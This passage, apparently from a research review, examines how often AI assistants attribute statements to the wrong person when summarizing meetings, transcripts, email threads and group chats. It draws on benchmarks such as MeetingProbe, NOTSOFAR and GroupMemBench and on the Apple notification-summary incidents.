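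The weakest assistant failed three times as often as the strongest but named the wrong speaker about five times as often. Better models therefore seem to improve faster at naming the right speaker than at the rest of the task. But the estimate for GPT-5.2-chat is based on only 19 answers, so from chance alone its true rate on such questions could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 0.9%.

The category is also narrower than misattribution as defined at the start, which includes crediting people with promises or decisions they never made. Four other categories contain errors of this sort. An assistant can present a tentative discussion as a decision, or invent an action item by giving someone a task or deadline that nobody assigned. It can get a speaker's reasons wrong, for example by reporting worries about cost when the person objected to how something looked. It can also list people as taking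 part in a discussion when the transcript doesn't show that they did. The same multiplication gives these estimates, as a percentage of all answers:

| Error | GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong speaker | 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Discussion presented as a decision | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Invented action item | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Wrong reasons given for a view | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
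| Unsupported list of participants | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| All five | 2.1 | 4.6 | 7.7 |

GPT-5.2-chat named the wrong speaker less than half as often as GPT-4.1 but invented action items just as often. Its users therefore have at least as much reason to worry about an invented promise, such as "Tom will send the contract by Friday", as about Tom's words appearing under Lena's name. The totals are rough because they include some errors about the whole group rather than a named person. They may also miss some wrong names, since each failure has only one label and an answer with a larger fault may be labeled for that instead.

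### How far the judge can be trusted

The researchers first tuned the judge's scoring rules on 150 answers to 50 questions. A third were good, a third were thin, and the researchers had deliberately spoiled the rest, for example by swapping speakers or adding false claims. They then froze the rules and tested the judge on 90 new answers about different meetings. Three judges running on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from another company, supplied the correct ratings, which the researchers checked against the transcripts. When the judge failed an answer, it was right 85% of the time, and it caught 81% of the answers that should have failed.

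In a second test, a model inserted one factual error into each of 239 good answers. The judge caught 93 of 95 speaker swaps but only 44 of 56 changed numbers. The judge therefore seems unlikely to miss a simple swap of two names, although naturally occurring errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

False alarms are a bigger concern. Bad answers were common in the 90-answer test, but only about one in 20 of GPT-5.2-chat's answers failed in the search. If the judge wrongly failed 2% of good answers, more than a third of that assistant's recorded failures would be false alarms. Nobody has measured how many of the 19 recorded misattributions are false alarms.

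The planner, the question writer and the judge also run on GPT-5.2, which is in the same model family as the strongest assistant. A judge may be lenient towards answers that resemble its own. Comparing the judge's ratings with Claude's only partly addresses this concern, because the comparison used constructed answers.

### Why the everyday rate could be lower or higher

The search was designed to find questions that assistants get wrong, so its failure rates should be higher than in normal use. In the five-transcript trial, choosing the kinds of reasoning at random cut failures by about 60%. If misattributions fell by the same proportion, GPT-5.2-chat would name the wrong speaker in about 0.2% of answers. Real users probably also ask many easier questions, such as when the next meeting is.

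A summary, however, makes many claims. If it attributes ten statements and each has a 0.6% chance of naming the wrong person, about 6% of summaries will contain a wrong name. At 0.2% per statement, about 2% will. These figures assume that the error rate for answering one question also applies to one claim in a summary, which nobody has tested. The rate in summaries could be lower, because a summary can leave out a difficult passage that a question would force the assistant to deal with. It could also be higher, because a summary has to cover the whole meeting, while a question directs the assistant to a single point.

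*DIAL-SUMMER* doesn't answer the question either, because the full summaries it covers are only of conversations between one person and an AI assistant. MeetingProbe covers larger meetings but has no summaries.

### Conversations that cause trouble

Having many speakers didn't by itself make a meeting harder. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 7.0% of questions about the four-person design meetings, 5.8% about the research meetings and 3.4% about the parliamentary sessions, one of which had 105 speakers. The other two assistants' failure rates followed the same order. Khairy and colleagues connect this with the way members of parliament take formal turns, while people in informal meetings change topic quickly and talk over one another.

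Length may also explain part of the difference, since the parliamentary transcripts had 133 to 393 turns and the others had 407 to 1,831. When an assistant failed on a parliamentary session, the failure was more often severe. All these rates cover every kind of failure, so errors in naming the speaker could follow a different pattern.

The researchers say an assistant that does well on standard questions could still fail on disagreements among several people, or on action items scattered across a long transcript. They give no separate failure rates for these situations, but we can infer likely errors from their error categories. Suppose Tom offers early in a meeting to call the supplier, and half an hour later Priya says that supplier questions need answers by Friday. If the assistant writes "Tom will call the supplier by Friday", it combines the two statements into a promise Tom didn't make.

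Similar views are also easy to confuse. If Priya says the budget is too tight and Tom says it is tight but workable, a small change of wording attributes Priya's opinion to Tom. When several people make nearly the same remark, an assistant may also have to say who raised the point first or who else supported it. Errors about who or what came first made up 8.6% of failures in MeetingProbe, and unsupported lists of participants made up another 3.3%.

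Khairy and colleagues put the 1,047 failed questions to the other assistants and to two models from other developers, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. All five models failed 124 of them. Each of the weaker OpenAI models failed more than half of the questions that GPT-5.2-chat failed, but GPT-5.2-chat failed only 17% to 20% of the questions that they failed. A stronger model therefore avoids many errors, but those it still makes tend to be on questions that are hard for the other models too.

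### Clinics and call centres

AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a consultation, provide the best evidence from daily use. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of the technology, explains that naming the wrong speaker can turn a clinician's question into a fact reported by the patient, or a relative's illness into the patient's own. Clinicians quoted in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* had seen such errors, including a spouse's transplant history recorded as the patient's. These problems arose when relatives, staff or interpreters were in the room.

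These reports don't give an error rate for correct transcripts, because most scribes start from audio and may have assigned a voice to the wrong person. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed written feedback from doctors at a large US hospital system. Of the safety-related comments, 37 (9.5%) concerned misattributed statements or mistaken identity, or about seven comments per 10,000 visits. The true number of errors could be far higher, because only 55 of the 470 doctors left any written feedback and a doctor who corrects a note has no need to report the error.

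More recently, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested scribes directly in *One note in three*. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial products, one of which received transcripts and two audio, and found at least one verified failure of some kind in 31.3% of the 565 notes. In one telephone consultation, the clinician says that they would normally examine the patient at this point but can't. The note still includes a physical examination describing the patient's rash. It presents what the patient said as something the clinician saw, which changes the source of the information without swapping any names.

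The 31.3% figure covers all kinds of failure and depends heavily on how strictly reviewers judge. Given the same evidence, the same reviewing model confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. A misattribution rate for scribes would also need a precise definition of an error.

There seems to be no published rate of wrong-speaker errors for customer service. *Increasing Faithfulness in Human-Human Dialog Summarization with Spoken Language Understanding Tasks* (Akani, Favre and colleagues, 2024) scored summaries of calls to the Paris transport authority on whether they conveyed the type of call and included the right names, dates and numbers. A summary could do well on both even if it attributed the agent's promise to the caller. Zhou and colleagues found that the conversations supported 95.8% of the facts in GPT-5's customer service summaries,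 but that figure doesn't separate wrong speakers from other errors.

### Testing newer models

No comparable results seem to exist for the models released in late 2026. GPT-5.2-chat is the newest assistant in MeetingProbe. Fox and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, but only to look for errors in notes that other software had written.

MeetingProbe's questions and judge are public, so anyone with access to a newer model can run the test. But the new model's score would not be directly comparable with those of the original assistants, because the failure set contains only questions that at least one of them failed. GPT-5.2-chat failed 32.4% of the set, but the set includes all 177 questions chosen because it had failed them. It failed fewer than one in five of the questions drawn from the other two assistants' failures. A new model that failed 25% of the whole set would therefore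 appear to beat GPT-5.2-chat when it might be no better.

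## How much goes wrong before the summary, when speech is turned into a labelled transcript?

Before an AI model summarizes a recorded meeting, other software turns the recording into a transcript labelled by speaker. When people share a room and a microphone, that transcript can contain far more mistakes than a current model adds when reading it. Most of these mistakes are missing words. Others are words attributed to the wrong speaker, which are most common where people talk over one another or answer in a word or two.

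Suppose Priya, Lena and Tom discuss the launch in person, with one recorder on the table. Priya asks, "So we're launching in March?" Lena says "No" before Priya has finished, and Tom says "Fine by me." The software has to transcribe the words, separate the voices, match the words to the voices and name each speaker. Products order or combine these steps differently, but any of them can lose Lena's "No" or attribute it to someone else.

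### Transcribing the words

Speech recognition usually gives each word a start and end time. Its standard score, the word error rate, is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Vispute and colleagues measured it for seven recognizers on NOTSOFAR, a research collection of office meetings recorded with distant microphones. The rates ranged from 30% to 39%, and for six of the seven, more than 70% of the errors were missing words.

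These rates somewhat overstate the damage. They count hesitations and false starts, which no summary needs, and they can penalize a recognizer for writing overlapping remarks in a different but equally valid order. NOTSOFAR is also hard, since about 30% of its speech overlaps. OpenAI's and Google's systems had error rates of 10% to 16% on the cleaner, computer-generated audio of *OSynth*.

If the recognizer drops Lena's "No", the transcript shows Priya asking about March and Tom agreeing, with every name correct. The summary "Tom agreed to March and nobody objected" would match that transcript.

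### Separating the voices

Diarization has its own score, the diarization error rate, which counts time instead of words:

DER = (missed speech + false alarms + speaker confusion) / total speech time

A false alarm is noise or silence that the software labels as speech, and speaker confusion is speech that it attributes to the wrong speaker. In *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (2025), Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues tested leading systems on 196.6 hours of phone calls, meetings and online video in five languages. The best system, the commercial service PyannoteAI, had an error rate of 11.2%. Missed speech was the largest part of the error, ahead of speaker confusion. The missed stretches averaged about 350 milliseconds and were mostly the starts and ends of longer turns.

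That test ignored small timing errors at the edges of turns. Vispute and colleagues counted these errors, and PyannoteAI's Precision-2 model had an error rate of 25.4% on the NOTSOFAR meetings.

A third of a second is about one word, which matters little in the middle of a speech, but the first word of a turn is often the answer to a question. A score based on time also gives short answers almost no weight. If Lena's "No" lasts 0.3 seconds, it is less than 0.01% of an hour-long meeting, so a system could miss every one-word answer and still have a good error rate.

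Some pipelines remove short remarks on purpose. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), a study of city council recordings, discards every segment shorter than half a second because most are coughs, microphone noise or brief crosstalk. This filter is reasonable for measuring how long residents speak, but in a notetaker it would delete Lena's objection.

Other systems fail to detect short remarks at all. *Indic DiarBench* (Mehendale, Mehndiratta and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on about 108 hours of conversation in 22 Indian languages. Google's Gemini 3 Pro missed 41.7% of speaking time, which the researchers attributed to unreliable timestamps and missed affirmations and interjections. Its transcription of the speech it did detect was still good.

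The same benchmark shows how much overlapping speech matters. The researchers took recordings with a microphone for each speaker and mixed them into one channel. On these recordings, the best system's error rate was 9.7% for Santali, where 6.5% of the speech overlapped, and 27.7% for Telugu, where 24.7% overlapped. The best system came from Sarvam AI, where the three lead researchers work, so the ranking of vendors deserves some caution, but the comparison between languages doesn't depend on that ranking.

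When two people talk at once, most of the error comes from leaving one of them out. *Surprise-Gated Memory for Live Speaker Diarization* (2026) breaks down an error of 13.7% on AMI, a collection of recorded business meetings. Missed overlapping speech accounts for about 6.8 of those points, and speaker confusion for only 2 to 2.5. The researchers tried eleven ways of adding the missing second speaker, but none reduced the error. The software picked the right person only about 15% to 17% of the time, so it added more mistakes than it removed.

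Diarization also has to work out how many people are present. In tests by Vispute and colleagues, systems got the exact number right in 33% to 73% of the NOTSOFAR meetings. If the software splits Tom's voice into two groups, a later step can still match both to Tom, but if it merges Tom and Marcus into one group, everything one of them says appears under the other's name. *Who Spoke When in Multi-Conversation* (2026), a benchmark for tracking known speakers across conversations, found that the type of grouping error mattered more than its size. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* found that mistakes in counting speakers harmed the final transcript more than other diarization errors did.

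### Matching words to voices

At this point the software may have two separate timelines, one of words and one of voices. *From Who Said What to Who They Are* (2025) describes a common way to join them, which gives each word to the voice segment in which the word starts. Lena's "No" starts while Priya is still talking. If diarization has marked only Priya's voice at that moment, the transcript will read:

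> Priya: So we're launching in March, no?

Every word is correct, but Lena's refusal has become part of Priya's question.

A word that falls outside every voice segment gets the label "Unknown speaker". The system then runs speech recognition on that stretch of audio again and keeps the word only if the second result is almost identical to the first. It could therefore transcribe a quiet "No" the first time and then drop it.

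Small timing errors also move words between speakers who take turns normally. In one example from *Lexical Speaker Error Correction* (2023), a speaker ends a sentence with "that should have been done", but the transcript attributes "done" to the next speaker. In another, people talk over each other, and the transcript attributes "consider", from the middle of one person's question, to someone else. A reader would probably notice both mistakes because they break up a sentence.

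A short answer is a whole sentence, so the transcript still reads normally when the answer is assigned to the wrong speaker. Short answers are also harder to assign by sound. Diarization compares voices using embeddings, lists of numbers that describe how a voice sounds, and a very short turn gives too little audio for a good one. *Listening to Multi-talker Conversations* (2024) suggests that short turns are also harder because developers usually train the software on longer utterances. In *Language Modelling for Speaker Diarization in Telephonic Interviews* (2025), a conventional system assigned more than half of the words to the wrong speaker in turns of fewer than six words. A system that also used the meaning of the words got 9% to 16% wrong in short turns.

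### Putting names to the voices

To replace labels such as "Speaker 2" with names, software can use stored voiceprints or look for clues in what people say.

*TIDES* (2026), a collection of recordings that follows teams over time, uses both methods. On a voice similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, recordings of the same speaker scored 0.89 and recordings of different speakers scored 0.34. The researchers also counted how often each voice said each name. People rarely say their own name, so a voice that keeps saying "Lena" probably isn't Lena's.

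Clues in the text to who is speaking work best in formal meetings. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) used a language model to match speaker labels to names in transcripts of council meetings, where members of the public almost always have to introduce themselves. Even so, where both the model and the human checkers found a name, the last names matched exactly in only 74% of cases. In most of the other cases, the model had given one participant's name to another. Colleagues at a weekly meeting don't introduce themselves, so a model has fewer clues to their names.

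A wrong name at this step does more damage than a misplaced word because it affects everything that voice says. The error can also carry over to the following week if the software saves a voiceprint under the wrong name and reuses it. Software can let participants correct the label. Someone could use a cloned voice to fool the matching, but most of these errors don't require bad intent.

### What cpWER counts

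The word error rate ignores speakers, and the diarization error rate ignores words. cpWER combines the two. It joins all the words of each speaker into one stream, does the same for the transcript, and pairs the streams in whichever way gives the fewest errors. The formula is

cpWER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words after this pairing, and *N* is the number of words people actually said.

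Suppose A says 16 words and B says 4, and the transcript has all 20 words right but puts B's remark under A. The plain word error rate is 0. For cpWER, B's stream is missing 4 words and A's stream has 4 extra ones:

cpWER = (0 + 4 + 4) / 20 = 40%

Only a fifth of the words are under the wrong name, but each counts twice, once as a deletion and once as an insertion, so the cpWER is 40%. A transcript that left out 8 of the 20 words and put the rest under the right names would get the same score, so cpWER alone doesn't show how many words are under the wrong name, or whether any are.

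On the NOTSOFAR meetings, the transcription services ElevenLabs and Deepgram had similar word error rates, 30.4% and 31.7%, but their cpWERs were 33.6% and 55.1%. A customer who compared only word error rates would think the services about equally good, although Deepgram was much worse at keeping the speakers apart.

*Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) separates the two kinds of error more carefully. It calculates a second score as if the software had assigned the speakers correctly, then subtracts it from cpWER to estimate how much of the error comes from attributing words to the wrong speaker. The second score is easy to game, which makes it unsuitable for ranking systems.

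### When labels change between meetings

cpWER misses some errors because it pairs the speakers separately for each meeting. Suppose Lena and Tom each say ten words in a meeting on Tuesday and ten in another on Thursday, and the software transcribes both meetings perfectly.

| | Speaker 1 | Speaker 2 | cpWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Lena | Tom | 0% |
| Thursday | Tom | Lena | 0% |

The labels are consistent within each meeting, so both transcripts score 0%. But an assistant that searches them for everything Speaker 1 promised will mix Lena's promises with Tom's.

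Speaker Identified cpWER, or SI-cpWER, uses the same formula but allows only one map from labels to people for the whole collection. If Speaker 1 is Lena on Tuesday, Speaker 1 must also be Lena on Thursday. Tuesday still has no errors, but on Thursday Lena's ten words appear under Tom's label and his ten appear under hers. If their Thursday words don't overlap, that makes 20 substitutions in the 40 words from both days, an SI-cpWER of 50%. The opposite map gives the same result.

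### A test of eight systems

Vispute and colleagues built their September 2026 study around this measure. They tested systems on all 129 meetings in the NOTSOFAR evaluation set, about 13 hours of audio in which the same 12 people recur, first as recorded and then with added noise. A third test used CHiME-6, a set of recordings of dinner parties in people's homes, which they cut into five-minute pieces to imitate a series of meetings. Every system started with no stored voices and had to recognize people when they came back.

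The five commercial services and two open research systems used the same PyannoteAI service to recognize voices across recordings. The eighth system, ThyVoice, did this itself. Lower scores are better, and the means cover all three tests.

| System | Mean cpWER | SI-cpWER, office | SI-cpWER, noisy office | SI-cpWER, dinner parties | Mean SI-cpWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThyVoice | 46.90 | 34.89 | 51.27 | 55.24 | 47.13 |
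| ElevenLabs | 40.47 | 36.13 | 53.89 | 74.22 | 54.75 |
| SE-DiCoW (open) | 41.87 | 32.24 | 49.54 | 83.88 | 55.22 |
| PyannoteAI | 49.55 | 44.80 | 69.35 | 65.30 | 59.82 |
| AssemblyAI | 50.79 | 48.26 | 58.30 | 77.41 | 61.32 |
| WhisperX (open) | 59.21 | 50.44 | 65.25 | 86.13 | 67.27 |
| OpenAI | 60.84 | 61.09 | 76.01 | 80.47 | 72.52 |
| Deepgram | 72.70 | 58.71 | 79.16 | 90.03 | 75.97 |

ElevenLabs ranks first on mean cpWER and ThyVoice ranks third. On SI-cpWER, which requires each person to keep the same identity throughout, ThyVoice moves to first with 47.13, ahead of ElevenLabs with 54.75. Most of the change comes from the dinner parties, where ElevenLabs has a cpWER of 44.25 but an SI-cpWER of 74.22, while ThyVoice's score rises by only 1.5 points.

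Some systems identified far more speakers than there were. The original office recordings had 12 speakers, but ThyVoice and AssemblyAI each identified 14, OpenAI 71 and PyannoteAI 75. With added noise, OpenAI's count rose to 124. An assistant using those records would file Lena's commitments under several different people.

The researchers built ThyVoice themselves, and its lead in the mean scores is less secure than it looks. They ran ElevenLabs three times on each set of office recordings because its results varied, and ElevenLabs's best run beat ThyVoice's only run on both sets. SE-DiCoW also beat ThyVoice on both, although its developers had trained it partly on other NOTSOFAR recordings. ThyVoice's overall lead therefore depends on the dinner parties, which come from only two recording sessions. The other systems might also do better with a different voice-matching service. The study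 gives good evidence that cpWER can hide serious identity errors, but weaker evidence that ThyVoice is the best product.

One of its smaller experiments shows how overlapping speech damages voiceprints. It compared two versions of ThyVoice on 20 office meetings, both of which transcribed overlapping speech without separating the voices. One version built voiceprints from clean speech only, while the other also used the overlaps. Their cpWERs were almost the same, at 42.5% and 42.9%, but SI-cpWER rose from 41.4% to 67.8% with the overlaps included. Overlapping speech can therefore do little extra harm to the current transcript but still make the speakers harder to recognize in later meetings.

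### What a list of names adds

In many workplaces, the software could use the meeting invitation or an address book to identify who is likely to be speaking. *OSynth*, from the notetaking company Otter.ai, measures how much this information helps. The researchers used language models to create 160 fictional organizations, with staff, projects, emails and 570 hours of meetings read by synthetic voices. They tested an OpenAI system and a Google Gemini system on 238 of the meetings.

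At the first level of context, each system received only the audio of one meeting. The second level added the system's own notes from earlier meetings. The third also included a list of names, voice samples, slides and emails.

| | Audio only | With its own earlier notes | With names, voices and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to the right person, OpenAI | 0.485 | 0.504 | 0.690 |
| Tasks given to the right person, Gemini | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.630 |
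| Same name across meetings, OpenAI | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.476 |
| Same name across meetings, Gemini | 0.265 | 0.254 | 0.349 |

Gemini's starting score of 0.069 is low in large part because of how the test worked. With only audio, a system can't identify a person's full name unless somebody says it, and Gemini, unlike OpenAI's system, got no credit for part of a name. The two starting scores therefore can't show which system was better at working out who had the task. Gemini's score rose to 0.630 partly because it then had the full names to choose from.

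Even with all the context, both systems gave people the same name across meetings less than half the time. Earlier notes barely helped, perhaps because they contained the system's own mistakes. In one example, a task belonged to Devon Ashby, a fictional employee. OpenAI's system gave it to "Bevan" at the first level and "Devin" at the second. It got the name right only when it had the staff list and voice samples.

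In a test of OpenAI's system on 50 meetings, names and documents improved accuracy on tasks more than voice samples did. Accuracy rose from 0.524 to 0.698 with voice samples alone, to 0.752 with names and documents alone, and to 0.792 with both. A company that doesn't want to store its employees' voiceprints could therefore get much of the benefit from a list of participants and the meeting's documents.

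More context can also make a mistake more convincing. In another example from *OSynth*, Yuki begins by saying "Already doing it." The first two versions of the transcript label the speaker as unknown. The version with the most context gets more of the technical terms right but wrongly names the speaker as Darren Okafor. With a colleague's full name in place of the "unknown" label, a reader has no reason to check who spoke.

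These are results for synthetic voices, and the researchers don't expect the exact numbers to carry over to real meetings.

### Which errors reach the summary

A summary leaves out most of what people said, so many transcript errors never reach it. *MEDSAGE* (2024) found this for medical conversations. Summaries made from a small speech recognizer's transcripts scored 23% lower for medical terms than summaries made from human transcripts. With a larger recognizer, the scores were almost the same.

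*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* tested the same question on the NOTSOFAR meetings. Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, wrote summaries of about 200 words from the transcripts of competing systems, and GPT-4o scored each summary against the correct transcript. The systems' error rates ranged from about 11% to 70% on a version of cpWER that also checks when people spoke. Yet most differences between the summaries' scores were small enough to be due to chance.

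The researchers conclude that language models are very good at recovering from transcription errors. That is plausible for missing words, because people repeat themselves and a summary needs only the main points. But one of their control tests suggests that the conclusion doesn't hold for names. They assigned a random speaker to every utterance in the correct transcripts, which produced an error rate of 114%. They report a clear drop in summary quality only for the two other controls, in which they deleted half the words.

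A model can't work out who said what in a whole meeting when every label is random. If the scores barely fell, GPT-4o most likely gave the names little weight. LLM judges were also only moderately good at spotting wrong speakers in *DIAL-SUMMER*, so the experiment is weak evidence that wrong labels are harmless.

It also left out one source of error, because the researchers matched each system's speaker numbers to those in the correct transcript before summarizing. A system therefore couldn't lose points for calling Lena "Speaker 2" instead of "Speaker 1". Real notetakers have no correct transcript to match against. Across all the summaries, higher transcript error went with lower factual consistency (a correlation of about −0.54). In early trials without an instruction to say who said what, the summaries were so general that the researchers found no such relationship.

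Language models can repair some speaker labels when the text contains enough clues. *DiarizationLM* (2024) trains a model to correct these labels in transcripts. The trained model can rejoin a split sentence and attribute an interruption such as "oh my" to the other person. Models without this training often deleted large parts of the transcript.

*OSynth* found a similar problem when its researchers asked a language model to correct only the vocabulary in poor transcripts from an open-source system. Although they told it not to summarize, it removed about a quarter of the words in an average turn across ten meetings. Adding a correction step to a weak recognizer may therefore remove short remarks that the recognizer had caught.

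A wrong speaker label is hardest to correct when anyone could have made the remark. A remark about legal approval points to Lena, but "I'll send it tomorrow" could be anybody's. If the transcript wrongly puts that line under Tom's name, the summary will probably say that Tom promised to send it, and only the recording or someone who was there can show that he didn't.

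## What happens with inboxes, threads and long group histories?

Emails and chat messages should be easier to attribute than speech, because each one comes with its sender's name. But a message may include text someone else wrote, or reply to something that no longer appears next to it.

### What a sender's name leaves out

Suppose Marcus joins the discussion about the March launch by email. His email program quotes the earlier messages in his reply and marks them with an indent, a ">" or a line such as "On Monday, Lena wrote". If an assistant's software drops those marks when it converts the email to plain text, Marcus seems to have written all of it.

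| Line in Marcus's email | Who wrote it | Name attached after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| "Fine by me if legal signs off." | Tom | Marcus |
| "I have approved nothing yet." | Lena | Marcus |
| "She told me to go ahead." | Marcus | Marcus |

Deleting all quoted text avoids this error but also removes the name that "she" refers to. If Marcus typed his answers between the quoted lines, it removes the questions he was answering too. Quotes can contain other quotes, and the depth of the marks shows who wrote each line. If Lena had quoted Tom, a converter that keeps only one level of marks would attribute his sentence to her.

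Forwarding causes a similar problem. If Tom forwards a supplier's price list with "FYI", the supplier's name appears only in the body of the email, and a summary could report that Tom offered those prices. When an email comes from a legal department's shared mailbox, the sender field names the department, and only a signature shows who wrote it. Without a signature, a summary can attribute the email only to "someone in legal". Signatures can also mislead, since an assistant who writes from a manager's account may sign with either name. Two colleagues called Tom have different addresses, but a model that receives only display names can't tell them apart.

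Editing a message can change what people seem to have agreed to. If Priya asks about April, Tom replies "yes", and she then changes "April" to "March", the thread shows Tom agreeing to March. A model can't detect the change without the edit history, which many programs don't pass on.

Replies also arrive out of order. Suppose Priya asks on Monday whether the printed manual can be dropped, and on Tuesday whether the launch can move to March. On Wednesday, Lena answers Monday's question with "Yes, fine". Email programs store an identifier for the message being answered, and chat programs store a similar link. A plain list sorted by time omits these links, so Lena's reply follows the question about March and seems to approve moving the launch.

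*ThreadSumm* (Olabisi, Mitra and Agrawal, 2026) deals with this structure in online forums, where replies and quotes branch like a tree. The system breaks a thread into short standalone statements, uses a language model to put them in a logical order, and writes several candidate summaries, from which it picks the best. It deliberately ignores timestamps and reply links because real data often lacks them. The method beat four others on most measures of coverage and factual consistency, but none of those measures covers who said what. Reordering statements for smoother reading could also put Lena's "yes" next to the wrong question.

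### What email research has measured

Early research on email threads had very little data. Feng and colleagues describe a 2007 project that annotated 39 threads from the energy company Enron. The project's researchers built a "fragment quotation graph", which splits emails into fragments and links each new fragment to the quoted text it responds to, preserving connections that are lost in plain text.

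Zhang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2021) built the first large collection, *EmailSum*, by paying people to summarize 2,549 threads of three to ten emails from a defunct technology company. None of the email archives they considered recorded which message answered which, so they rebuilt the threads by removing "Re:" and "Fwd:" from subject lines, grouping emails with the same subject and sorting them by time. They cut a thread at any email that shared no participants with the earlier ones.

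In one study of email thread summaries, the models' two most frequent errors were confusing the sender with the receiver and missing why someone had written, for example to raise a concern or announce a decision. In one thread, Diana confirms that a software installer contains two fixes, but in the summary Nilesh tells Diana this. Human raters gave the summary 3.3 out of 5 for faithfulness, so the swapped names didn't lower its score much. The automatic metric ROUGE was no help either, since its correlation with people's preferences was 0.14 at best and near zero or negative for long summaries.

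Zhang and colleagues didn't count how often the models swapped names, and the models are now very old. Newer work on email mostly tests other abilities. *EnronQA* (2025) contains 528,304 questions about 103,638 emails in 150 inboxes, but it tests whether a system can find the right email and answer from it. In *EmailBench*, Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026) gave models 206 tasks in an invented mailbox of 65 messages, such as sorting mail or arranging a meeting from a thread. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 33.5% of the tasks, even though 99.7% of its commands ran without an error. A command can run without an error even if it acts on the wrong person's message. The graders check for correctness, completeness and invented content but don't score attribution separately, so the 66.5% failure rate doesn't show how often the models made attribution errors.

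Nobody appears to have published how often a current assistant credits a statement in an email to the wrong person, even though companies now widely offer email summaries. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* describes summaries of emails with dozens of replies, while the threads in *EmailSum* stop at ten.

### False headlines under the BBC's name

The best-documented product failure involved news alerts. In December 2024, an iPhone feature that summarizes notifications merged several BBC News alerts into one, part of which read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself, and the BBC had never reported that he had. The notification carried the BBC's name and logo, so readers could reasonably think the BBC had written it.

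The BBC complained to Apple and found more examples in January 2025. One notification said Luke Littler had won the world darts championship before he had played the final. Another named Rafael Nadal in a story about a different tennis player coming out as gay. An earlier summary of *New York Times* alerts said Israel's prime minister had been arrested, when a court had only issued a warrant.

In these cases the app's name and logo served as the speaker label. The label correctly showed who had sent the original alerts, but the summary that Apple's software put underneath was wrong. Apple first promised to make clearer which text was a summary. With the next iPhone update, in January 2025, it switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps and put the remaining summaries in italics. Later in 2025 it offered news summaries again as an option, with a warning that they could change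 a headline's meaning.

Italics help only readers who know what they mean, and the publisher's name still appears above words it didn't write. Switching off news summaries solved the problem for news, but the feature continued to summarize personal messages. We know about the false headlines because the BBC could compare them with its own reporting and had the standing to complain. These incidents don't show how often summaries of private chats go wrong.

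### Searching a year of messages

An assistant that answers questions about a whole inbox or a year of group chat usually can't read everything each time. It can search the original messages and give the model the best matches. Alternatively, a memory system can have a language model turn messages into short notes as they arrive, then search the notes later. Notes take less computation to read, but anything they omit, including a speaker's name, is lost unless the system also keeps the original messages.

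*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on invented workplace conversations. GPT-5 wrote 30,000 messages for each of four fields (technology, finance, healthcare and manufacturing), with 6 to 18 participants per field. Software chose who would write each message and what it would reply to, so the conversations branch like real threads. About a quarter of the replies challenge an earlier point, some messages contain deliberate mistakes, and 352 decisions are later reversed. GPT-5 judged the conversations almost as realistic as the researchers' own work chats, but this is weak evidence because it was judging its own writing.

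Every question comes from a particular participant, and the right answer can depend on who is asking. In one example, a compliance officer asks, "Who do I need aligned on formatting rules?" The officer had earlier written that finance and data engineering needed to agree on them. Other people had made similar requests with different lists of teams, so an assistant has to find the officer's message.

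The six kinds of question test whether a system can:

- link facts from distant messages;
- follow a decision that changed;
- recognize something that people in different jobs call by different names;
- work out who "I" is;
- reason about dates;
- decline to answer when the conversation has no answer.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, in the same order. BM25 is keyword search, which ranks messages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Embedding search looks for similar meanings. The other systems first process the conversation into notes, graphs or stored passages.

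| System | Linked facts | Changed decisions | Different terms | Who "I" is | Dates | No answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 40.1 | 25.2 | 14.2 | 40.8 | 54.9 | 78.0 | 43.2 |
| Embedding search | 36.3 | 23.4 | 21.7 | 46.9 | 32.7 | 75.2 | 38.0 |
| GraphRAG | 12.1 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 14.3 | 5.6 | 67.0 | 20.6 |
| Mem0 | 22.0 | 4.7 | 11.3 | 20.4 | 16.7 | 82.6 | 25.7 |
| MemGPT | 22.5 | 17.8 | 20.8 | 28.6 | 12.4 | 78.0 | 28.2 |
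| A-Mem | 35.2 | 22.4 | 26.4 | 46.9 | 23.5 | 67.9 | 35.1 |
| HippoRAG | 39.6 | 27.1 | 30.2 | 42.9 | 29.6 | 75.2 | 39.7 |
| Hindsight | 42.3 | 17.8 | 37.7 | 40.8 | 54.9 | 77.1 | 46.0 |

The best system, Hindsight, answered 46.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 43.2% for keyword search, a difference of about 20 answers on a test of just over 700 questions. Building Hindsight's notes cost an average of $32 per field, while keyword search needed no model for this step. No system correctly answered more than 27.1% of the questions about changed decisions.

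The overall scores also make the systems look better than they are, because some questions can't be answered from the conversation and a system gets credit for saying so. Without those questions, Hindsight scores about 40%, keyword search about 37%, and Mem0 about 16%, down from 25.7%. Mem0 was the best at declining to answer, which the researchers attribute to how little it had stored.

Some columns are based on few questions. *EGCForest* (2026), which describes another memory design, reports only 49 questions that depend on working out who "I" is, so differences of a few points in that column mean little.

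### Where the answer gets lost

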